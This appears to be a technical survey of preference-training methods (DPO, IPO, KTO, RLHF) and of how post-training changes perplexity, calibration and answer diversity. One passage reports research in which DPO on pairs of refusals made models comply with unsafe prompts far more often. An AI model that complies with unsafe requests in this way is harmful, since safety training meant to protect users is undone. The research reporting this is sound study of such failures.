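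Even a perfectly trained DPO model need not make the preferred answer the more likely of the two. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show that if a share α of people prefer y_w, the optimum satisfies

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

The reference model makes C one-sixth as likely as A, so with β at 1, C overtakes A only if more than 86% of people prefer it to A. Real models also fall well short of this optimum. Chen and colleagues found that preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a DPO version of Zephyr 7B, gave the preferred answer the higher probability less than 60% of the time on common datasets, and that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a measure closer to the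 loss: how often training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. A pair can count as a success on this measure even if both answers have lost probability.

### When one answer always wins

In RLHF, developers can raise β to keep the model closer to the reference. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that this can fail under DPO. Suppose everyone prefers y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model can give y a 100% chance of winning only if its reward is infinitely higher. At the optimum, the odds of y′ against y are

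π*(y′) / π*(y) = (π_ref(y′) / π_ref(y)) · e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))/β)

An infinite difference divided by any finite β is still infinite, so y′ gets probability zero. The same result follows from the loss, because −log σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows and no finite h minimises it. β affects only how quickly the loss flattens out.

People may rarely agree unanimously, but preference datasets often record them as if they did. A dataset with one judgement per pair records every preference as 100%. Even with three labellers per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer will win all three votes about half the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less exposed to this problem because its reward model doesn't fit such data perfectly. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has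 no separate reward model.

Their alternative, IPO (identity preference optimization), replaces the unbounded reward with a probability. Its objective is

P(π preferred to μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the first term is the chance that a person prefers an answer from the policy to one from a fixed comparison distribution μ. It can never exceed 1, so it cannot overwhelm the penalty. The coefficient τ plays the role of β. At the optimum, the margin between two answers equals the difference in their average win rates against μ, divided by τ. Azar and colleagues turn this condition into a squared error and replace the unknown win rates with the recorded judgements, which gives, up to a constant factor,

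L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²

In an example with two answers, the first always beats the second, and the reference model and μ both give each answer a probability of one half. The first answer's average win rate against μ is 3/4, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, which it beats half the time. The second's is 1/4. IPO's optimal margin is therefore 1/(2τ), which gives the first answer a probability of 0.62 if τ is 1 and 0.993 if τ is 0.1. DPO would push that probability towards 1 at either setting.

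The IPO gradient contains the same bracketed term as DPO's, with a weight proportional to 1/(2τ) − h. Once the margin h passes its target, the weight turns negative, and training starts to lower the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Azar and colleagues compared the methods on problems with three or four possible answers rather than on language models. After 18,000 steps on three consistent judgements, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the winner for every τ, while IPO kept a spread of answers when τ was large. Developers normally stop training a language model long before it reaches such an extreme, so these tests are stronger evidence that DPO's objective is flawed than that the flaw matters in practice.

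### One family of losses and its penalty

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and IPO as two members of one family. Any convex function f that slopes downwards at zero gives a loss f(βh). For DPO, f(u) is log(1 + e^(−u)). For IPO it is (u − 1)², with β equal to 2τ. While the model is still close to the reference and h is small, the average loss is approximately

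f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[h] + ½ f″(0) · β² · E[h²]

Since f′(0) is negative, lowering the middle term raises the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones. The last term penalises departures from the reference in either direction. Relative to the middle term, it is twice as strong for IPO as for DPO at the same β, so a developer who switches between them should not keep the same β. Further from the reference, IPO's loss starts to rise, while DPO's only flattens.

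This penalty differs from RLHF's KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty has the same gradient, up to a constant, as a squared-margin penalty on pairs sampled from the current model, whereas DPO and IPO compute their penalties on pairs in the dataset. Suppose again that the data contains only A and C, and that training moves the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.06, 0.93 and 0.01. A is still six times as likely as C, so h and the penalty are both zero. But the KL divergence from the reference is 0.89 nats, almost all of it due to B, which the penalty doesn't cover.

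In summarisation experiments, the two penalties rose and fell together when β was large, but the link weakened when β was small and the model moved far from the reference. The losses in this family had similar trade-offs between quality and KL divergence, with quality first rising and then falling as the model moved away from the reference. Once Tang and colleagues had tuned β separately for each loss, the losses performed about equally well. Choosing β well therefore seems to matter more than choosing between DPO and IPO, at least on this task.

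### Single answers marked good or bad

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs. Each training example is one answer with a mark of good or bad, which a company might get from a thumbs-up button. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. With ρ = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

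λ_D · [1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))] for a good answer

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))] for a bad answer

KTO's reference point z₀ is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref). Sampling new answers to measure it would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative result with zero. z₀ sets the level that a good answer's log-ratio has to exceed. If training raised the probability of good answers along with everything else the model tends to write, z₀ would rise too, and the loss would barely improve. No gradient passes through z₀, so it does not pull the model back toward the reference model as RLHF's penalty does.

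The weight λ_D sets how much good answers count, and λ_U sets how much bad answers count. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both to 1 by default, and otherwise recommend that the total weight on good answers be between 1 and 1.5 times the total on bad ones. If there are ten bad answers for every good one and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

For a good answer, the KTO update is an SFT update multiplied by λ_D · β · s(1 − s), where s is σ(β(ρ − z₀)). For a bad answer, the sign is reversed and λ_U replaces λ_D. The factor s(1 − s) peaks at 0.25 when ρ equals z₀ and approaches zero as ρ moves far from z₀ in either direction. If β(ρ − z₀) is −5 for a good answer, the factor is 0.007, whereas DPO's factor for a pair with βh at −5 is 0.993. KTO thus gives almost no weight to the examples whose labels most contradict the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong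 labels, but acknowledge that it can also discard hard examples that are correctly labelled.

In the KTO paper's tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though splitting pairs into single answers removes the information about which answers were compared. KTO also beat DPO on Mistral 7B when trained on only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%.

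### A lower loss with a less likely answer

In the three-answer example, suppose labellers prefer C to A, β and τ are both 1, and training changes the probabilities as shown below. For KTO, C is marked good and A bad, the reference point is 0, and both weights are 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (rejected) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability of B (not judged) | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Probability of C (preferred) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
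| Margin h | 0 | 0.88 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.348 |
| IPO loss | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| KTO term for C | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| KTO term for A | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A and C both became less likely, but the DPO loss halved because A's probability fell by a larger factor. All the lost probability went to B, which no labeller judged. A next-token loss on C would have risen from 2.30 to 2.53 nats.

The IPO loss has also fallen. The margin is already past its target of 0.5, so the next IPO update would lower C relative to A and would not help restore C. KTO has a separate term for C, which has become worse, but A's term has improved by more. With the actual KL divergence of 0.39 as the reference point, the terms are 0.65 for C and 0.18 for A, and their total is still lower than at the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can lower good answers along with bad ones if the learning rate is too high.

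DPO could not produce this result if every answer had its own independent score. A small DPO step would then add some amount δ to C's score and subtract δ from A's. C's log-probability would change by about δ(1 − π(C) + π(A)), which is always positive. But in a neural network, all answers share the same weights, so a step that changes one answer's score also changes the scores of others.

### Why preferred answers become less likely

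Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the probability of preferred answers *likelihood displacement*. They produced it with one-token answers and a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After SFT, they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". At its lowest point, the probability of "No" had fallen from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. In other cases the probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word without a capital letter.

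Their explanation starts from how a model scores the next token. It computes one vector for the context and multiplies it by a fixed-length vector for each token. To raise "No" above "Never", training moves the context vector in the direction of the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If the tokens are similar, their shared components cancel out, and the remaining difference can point towards another token's vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors are single numbers: 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so DPO increases the context value. An increase of 1 adds 2 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from "No" and 3 from "Never". "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

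For longer answers, the theory also involves the context vectors along the way. Razin and colleagues add these up over each answer to get H_w for the preferred answer and H_l for the rejected one, and define a similarity score (CHES) as

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, each group with a different score. On UltraFeedback, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating two answers did not predict the effect.

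The most serious case came from an attempt to make models safer. The researchers had a model write two answers to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as preferable. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of prompts, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. As with "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one refusal to another moved probability to answers that complied.

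Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement, though widespread, is often harmless there. Yang and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers on both training and test prompts. When Kim and colleagues took a single gradient step on one pair, the preferred answer and another answer of similar meaning both became more likely. After a step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to such similarities between answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes several patterns, including one in which probability concentrates on outputs the model already favoured and one in which already unlikely answers lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

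### Putting a next-token term back

A simple remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer:

L = −log σ(βh) − α log π(y_w|x)

The new term depends on the preferred answer's own probability, so the loss now rises when both answers become less likely by the same factor. In the three-answer example, the move in the table lowers the DPO loss by 0.345 and raises the added term by 0.223α, where α is the term's weight, so the total still falls unless α is above about 1.5. SLiC, another method that trains directly on preference pairs, included a language-modelling term in its original form, before DPO became popular.

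In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the fall in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by training with plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity scores. This filtering removes uninformative pairs instead of counteracting one of their effects, as the added term does.

Other remedies change the preference loss. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor f below 1, so that lowering that answer's probability reduces the loss less. With f at 0.5, the change in the table would reduce the loss to 0.543 instead of 0.348. Smaller factors protect the preferred answer more but separate the two answers less, and Yang and colleagues recommend staying close to 1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other measures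 of how far the model departs from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

### How the choice of pairs changes the result

These losses constrain the model only on the answers in the data, so the choice of answers is part of the objective. Pan and colleagues found that better preferred answers consistently improved DPO's results, but varying the quality of the rejected answers while keeping the preferred ones fixed made little difference. They also analysed a version in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones, and concluded that it essentially reduces to SFT. This is easiest to see at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. The average of ∇ log π over a model's own samples is zero, so the updates on rejected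 answers cancel out on average and only the SFT updates remain.

DPO does not always work better when the model writes both answers in each pair. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either UltraFeedback's answers or the model's own, and used the same preference model to label both sets. They measured how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers, correcting for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 24.6% to 34.0% on its own answers but only to 27.7% on UltraFeedback's. An SFT version of Zephyr 7B rose from 8.1% to 13.7% on its own answers and to 20.8% on UltraFeedback's. After that first round on UltraFeedback's answers, however, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback's. The better source of pairs can therefore change during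 training. Sun and colleagues propose that training first requires varied answers and later requires good ones, and they tested this idea on five models and with a second training method.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, sampling can change which answer IPO makes most likely. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 95% prefer Y to Z. If the three answers appear equally often in the comparisons, and an answer compared with itself counts as 50%, Y has a higher average win rate than X, 62% to 57%, because it beats Z so often. With a uniform reference model, IPO then makes Y the most likely answer. If Z makes up only 10% of the sampled answers and X and Y share the rest equally, X has the higher average, 56% to 50%.

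When preferences do fit the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks answers correctly, but sampling mostly from the better ones can widen the gaps between answers and reduce variety. These effects can build up when developers train in rounds, using the latest model to write the answers and as the new reference. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some settings, the policy then oscillates between answers or collapses onto very few. They find similar behaviour for DPO.

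### The five methods compared

In the table, h is the margin between a preferred and a rejected answer, and ρ is the log-ratio of a single answer to the reference model.

| Method | Data | Objective | Role of the reference model | Next-token term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human comparisons for the reward model, then the policy's own answers | Maximise average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL penalty on the policy's own answers | None as standard; PPO-ptx adds one on pretraining text |
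| RLAIF | An AI judge's comparisons or ratings, and the policy's own answers | Same as RLHF | Same as RLHF | None as standard |
| DPO | Pairs of answers, usually fixed in advance | Minimise −log σ(βh) | Baseline for the margin; no limit on the margin if one answer always wins | None as standard; some variants add one on preferred answers |
| IPO | Pairs of answers, usually fixed in advance | Minimise (h − 1/(2τ))² | Baseline for the margin, which has a finite target | None as standard |
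| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Minimise λ_D[1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))] for good answers and λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))] for bad ones | Baseline for each answer, and used to estimate z₀ | None as standard |

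## Next-token prediction measured before and after post-training

Post-trained models predict ordinary text noticeably worse than the base models they came from. They also tend to be overconfident when they answer questions, and their answers to the same prompt vary less. Researchers have measured all three effects repeatedly. They are less sure how much of each effect comes from preference training, and whether a model has lost the knowledge behind its earlier predictions or still has it but no longer reflects it in its probabilities.

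### Perplexity on ordinary text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions that had gone through RLHF, including Meta's own Llama 2 Chat. The comparison used nine text collections: three typical of pretraining data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two of news stories and papers that appeared after the models' development, one of instructions with answers, and three of chat conversations. Perplexity was consistently higher after RLHF, even on the chat data.

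Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, give a sense of the size of the effect. They measured perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, code, papers, books and encyclopaedia articles:

| | Base model, 7B | Post-trained model, 7B | Base model, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.86 | 13.91 | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.80 | 12.76 | 8.76 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the increase in perplexity after post-training corresponds to 0.34 nats of added loss per word for Llama 2 and 0.26 for OLMo 2. The smaller base models have a loss only 0.12 and 0.11 nats higher than the larger ones. Post-training therefore raised the loss two to three times as much as roughly halving the size of the model.

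Post-training improved some predictions even where the average got worse. Tjuatja and Neubig also searched for groups of similar words in similar contexts that one model predicted clearly better than the other. They found 26 such groups for Llama 2 7B. The chat version did better on 17 of them, including conversational phrases, some grammatical constructions and several features of narrative style. The base model was better at source attributions and archival formatting. These groups cover only part of the text, so the chat version's gains are compatible with a worse average.

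RLHF models predict chat data worse, even though they are trained for chat, because RLHF rewards good answers rather than imitation. A model that has learned to write one kind of good answer will give low probability to the ordinary answers in a transcript. This result rules out that the models merely specialised in predicting conversations, but it doesn't show that they understand conversations less well.

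Overconfidence alone could also raise perplexity. In the earlier example of a context that continues with "all" 70% of the time, a model that assigns "all" a 90% probability has a higher loss even though it ranks the two continuations correctly. Li and colleagues checked for this with LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a story passage. After RLHF, the average number of wrong tokens ranked above the right one rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for Llama 2 7B and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B version, so the ranking had changed too. Accuracy on the exact word fell from 68.4% to 56.7% for the 7B model but only from 67.6% to 66.5% for the 70B model.

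To see whether the predictive ability was still in the weights, Li and colleagues trained the base and RLHF models further on text from each collection. The RLHF models still predicted worse than the base models. This suggests that RLHF did more than change the final output in a way that a little training could reverse. But the extra training also improved the base models, which raised the level the RLHF models had to reach. A more direct test of lost knowledge would measure how much training an RLHF model needs to regain the base model's original perplexity. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovery is not trivial.

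### More certain about its own text

The RLHF models were more certain than the base models on text they had written themselves, where they gave the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models' average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. But on human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, counting every token with a probability above one in a hundred million.

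Li and colleagues then compared whole answers by sampling 100 continuations for each of 80 short prompts. With the same sampling settings, the RLHF model's output was much less varied. When they sampled from the full distribution, 94% of four-token sequences from Llama 2 70B were distinct, compared with 53% from its RLHF version. For the main comparison, they restricted the base model to its more probable tokens so that both models produced a similar variety of short sequences.

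Long sequences still recurred far more often in the RLHF model's answers. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers to it, and about a quarter shared a 25-token sequence, roughly a sentence. The model's answers about the differences between Python and JavaScript varied in detail but repeated the same long phrases in the same order. Li and colleagues call these phrases "anchor spans" and compare them to an outline.

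### Whether acting and predicting conflict

Li and colleagues interpret the repetition as helping the model write long answers. An answer can go wrong at any token, and later tokens build on the mistake. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining an answer, only about 5% of 300-token answers would avoid this. Returning to phrases that the model can reliably continue reduces the risk. They add that an agent gains nothing from planning if its choices don't affect what happens next, and that a model whose later tokens are highly random is close to that position.

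Predicting documents requires the opposite, because a news story can continue in many ways and a good predictor has to keep that uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed capacity must therefore give up some predictive ability in order to act well. As evidence that RLHF models plan further ahead, they trained a linear model to predict upcoming tokens from the network's internal state. The linear model predicted the RLHF model's next few tokens better than the base model's. That is consistent with planning, but it would also happen if the RLHF model's text were merely easier to predict.

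The argument shows that a model cannot be both narrow and broad in the same context, but it doesn't rule out a network that is narrow when answering a user and broad when reading a news story. The models' extra certainty on their own text suggests that they already make a distinction like this. These experiments don't show whether the models lack the capacity to do both well. Even a network with enough capacity could get worse at predicting news stories, since the standard RLHF objective doesn't cover them.

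The comparisons also mix training stages. The RLHF models and the OLMo 2 model that Tjuatja and Neubig tested after DPO had all been through SFT first, and SFT on a narrow set of answers can by itself raise perplexity on other text. The perplexity results are therefore good evidence about the effect of post-training as a whole, but weak evidence about how much of it comes from preference training.

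### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and gives its chosen option a probability of 80% each time. It is calibrated if 80 answers are right. If post-training raises the probability to 95% and the same 80 answers are right, accuracy has not changed, but confidence now exceeds it by 15 percentage points. The average loss for predicting whether the choice is right has risen from 0.50 to 0.64 nats. Researchers usually group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives the *expected calibration error*.

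The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but RLHF made the probabilities it gave to answers markedly less reliable. The two versions still did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI gave them.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran each post-trained model with and without the special markers that set out a conversation, to separate the effect of the chat format from that of the training.

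| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat format) | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained (plain format) | Calibration error, post-trained (chat format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
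| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training added an average of 0.13 to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 0.03. The format mattered more when the researchers asked a model how confident it was in a given answer. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the error without retraining. But the post-trained models were less well calibrated than the base models with all three ways of asking.

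*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 Chat was more sensitive to the wording of a question than its base model, which was already well calibrated on individual phrasings.

### Why the loss function matters for calibration

Next-token training directly rewards a model for being calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Lowering its probability for the favoured answer in all such cases would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any such correction that the network can easily learn, which is plausible but not proved.

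This theory also covers answers of several words. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different sequences with the same meaning, so Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Preference training is not the only cause of poor calibration, because base models also became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. The theory predicts this, since a model can't estimate how likely it is to give a particular answer before it has worked through the problem.

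One of their comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. The version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly worse calibrated than the base and SFT-only versions. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Qwen3-4B, where SFT cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, but DPO and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Both results fit the theory, since SFT keeps the next-token loss while DPO and GRPO replace it.

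The RLHF formula shows how a model can become overconfident without losing knowledge. Suppose a model can't tell a set of questions apart, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. A calibrated model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. With the calibrated model as the reference and β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of A by e², which raises its probability to 92%. At a β of 0.02, the probability exceeds 99.99%, though A is still right only 60% of the time. The network may still represent that 60% somewhere, but the probability it gives A is now the chance that it will choose A and no longer estimates the chance that A is right.

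Attempts to repair calibration are consistent with this but don't prove it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reduces overconfidence by fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant subject, and *Know When You're Wrong* proposes another round of SFT after reinforcement learning, but either kind of training could uncover estimates the model still had or teach it new ones. Developers also have little reason to make such repairs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

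### Which stage narrows the answers

An early controlled study found that RLHF makes answers less varied than SFT alone does. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used models based on LLaMA 7B for summarising Reddit posts and for following instructions. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much these differed in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a given input and, by some measures, also made outputs for different inputs more alike. But the RLHF models performed better than the SFT models, including on unfamiliar kinds of input.

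Kirk and colleagues started from the SFT model, so their result doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity at every stage for Olmo 3, a family of 7B models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

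| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | 93% |

SFT removed most of the diversity in the Think models, whose training answers came from only two other AI models. The Instruct models' training answers came from more sources. Their SFT started from the Think SFT model but raised diversity from 38% back to 62% of the base level. SFT therefore narrows or broadens the output depending on the training answers. DPO then removed over a third of the remaining diversity in Instruct but only about a tenth in Think, where little remained. The apparent effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on which of the two is studied.

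Other staged comparisons also disagree about how much preference training adds to the effect of SFT. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that answers to the same prompt already read like paraphrases of one another after SFT, and that DPO and reinforcement learning add only a little to this similarity. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), preference training had about as large an effect as SFT. Researchers asked models to produce outcomes with stated probabilities and measured the distance between the requested and actual frequencies. For OLMo 2, the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. For a fair coin, a distance of 0.24 would mean getting one side 74% of the time, and 0.44 would mean 94%. The gap between base and post-trained versions also appeared in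 a Mistral model whose developers describe only SFT.

The method of preference training also affects how varied the outputs are, but the SFT data can nearly eliminate the differences between methods. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news. On a scale where higher means more varied meanings, SFT scored 0.46, KTO 0.41, GRPO 0.35, DPO 0.24 and PPO 0.21. In runs that included SFT on news summaries, every method scored 0.30 or 0.31.

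Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained on one programming test, so nearly all of it came from the removal of wrong answers. The share remaining was 38% on another programming test, 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect in this way. An AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 attempts at a story contained the equivalent of only 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9. The Think model's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content.

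*Is Convergence Inevitable?* raises the possibility that SFT only exposes a similarity already present in the base model. A base model's outputs look varied partly because they come in many formats, and selecting one format would remove that variety, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But diversity recovered in the Instruct models, which shows that the choice of training answers also matters, since both versions were already answering questions. Measuring the base model's diversity among direct answers only would help separate the two effects.

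### Competing explanations for the narrowing

Any narrowing from SFT occurs without a reward, human rater or KL penalty. SFT lowers the next-token loss on its training answers, so if those answers are all alike, a model that fits them well will produce a narrow range of answers. The other explanations concern what preference training and reinforcement learning add.

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the objective, whose optimum magnifies small differences in reward and preserves the reference model's imbalance between equally good answers. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For two good answers with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a β of 0.1, the rarer one needs a bonus of 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding such bonuses to good but unlikely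 answers. The outputs of language models and molecule-design models became more diverse without losing quality, which is fairly strong evidence that the objective contributes to the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also changes the rewards, dividing each one by the outcome's current probability so that the KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse.

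Another explanation is that developers set β too low. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree, RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority's preference. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one answer, 40% prefer another, and the reference model gives both the same probability. With β at 1, the optimal model gives the first answer a 60% probability. With β at 0.1, the top of the range that developers typically use, it gives that answer 98%. This fits within the first explanation, since β determines how strongly the objective magnifies differences. However, raising β also weakens the model's preference for answers that really are better.

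The optimum of the training objective does not fully explain the RL-Zero models' diversity. They were trained without a KL penalty, so the objective allowed them to collapse completely onto the highest-scoring answers, yet they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. They also improved much less than Think, with 50–61% accuracy on school mathematics problems compared with 93%. Training can stop far from the optimum, so its effect on diversity also depends on how far it goes.

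A further explanation is that raters like familiar text. If they do, the reward model will learn to add something like ε log π_ref(y) to the score of each answer, where ε measures the strength of the taste. The optimum then becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + ε/β) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward for everything else. Suppose that two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1. Raters would choose the more familiar answer only about 52% of the time. With β at 0.1, that slight bias changes the odds between the answers from 2:1 to 4:1, and with β at 0.02 it changes them to 64:1. Without the bias, the odds would stay at 2:1 for any β. The stage-by-stage comparisons can't detect this effect, because they don't compare the rewards of equally good answers that differ in familiarity.

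## Where base and post-trained models differ, by token and by situation

When a base model and its post-trained version continue the same partly written answer, they usually give the highest probability to the same next token. They differ mostly in style and in how they open an answer, and safety training changes the first few tokens far more than later ones. Those first tokens can determine what the whole answer says, so behaviour can change a lot even when few tokens do. Whether the change also appears in situations unlike the training examples depends heavily on what those examples contain.

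### Ranking the chosen tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model one token at a time. The chat model answered a prompt, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

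Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and about 8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues give slightly lower shifted shares of 5–7% for three pairs of 7B models compared separately. Of the three post-trained models, only Llama 2 Chat had gone through RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only SFT, so the pattern doesn't depend on preference training.

An invented example shows how the count works. A user asks which breed of dog is the smallest, and the chat model replies "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." If each word is one token, the base model might rank them like this:

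| Chosen token | Base model's probability | Rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | 0.002 | 40 | Shifted |
| you | 0.98 | 1 | Unshifted |
| for | 0.75 | 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | 0.25 | 2 | Marginal |
| ! | 0.35 | 2 | Marginal |
| The | 0.50 | 1 | Unshifted |
| smallest | 0.60 | 1 | Unshifted |
| breed | 0.50 | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | 0.80 | 1 | Unshifted |
| the | 0.90 | 1 | Unshifted |
| Chihuahua | 0.90 | 1 | Unshifted |
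| . | 0.60 | 1 | Unshifted |

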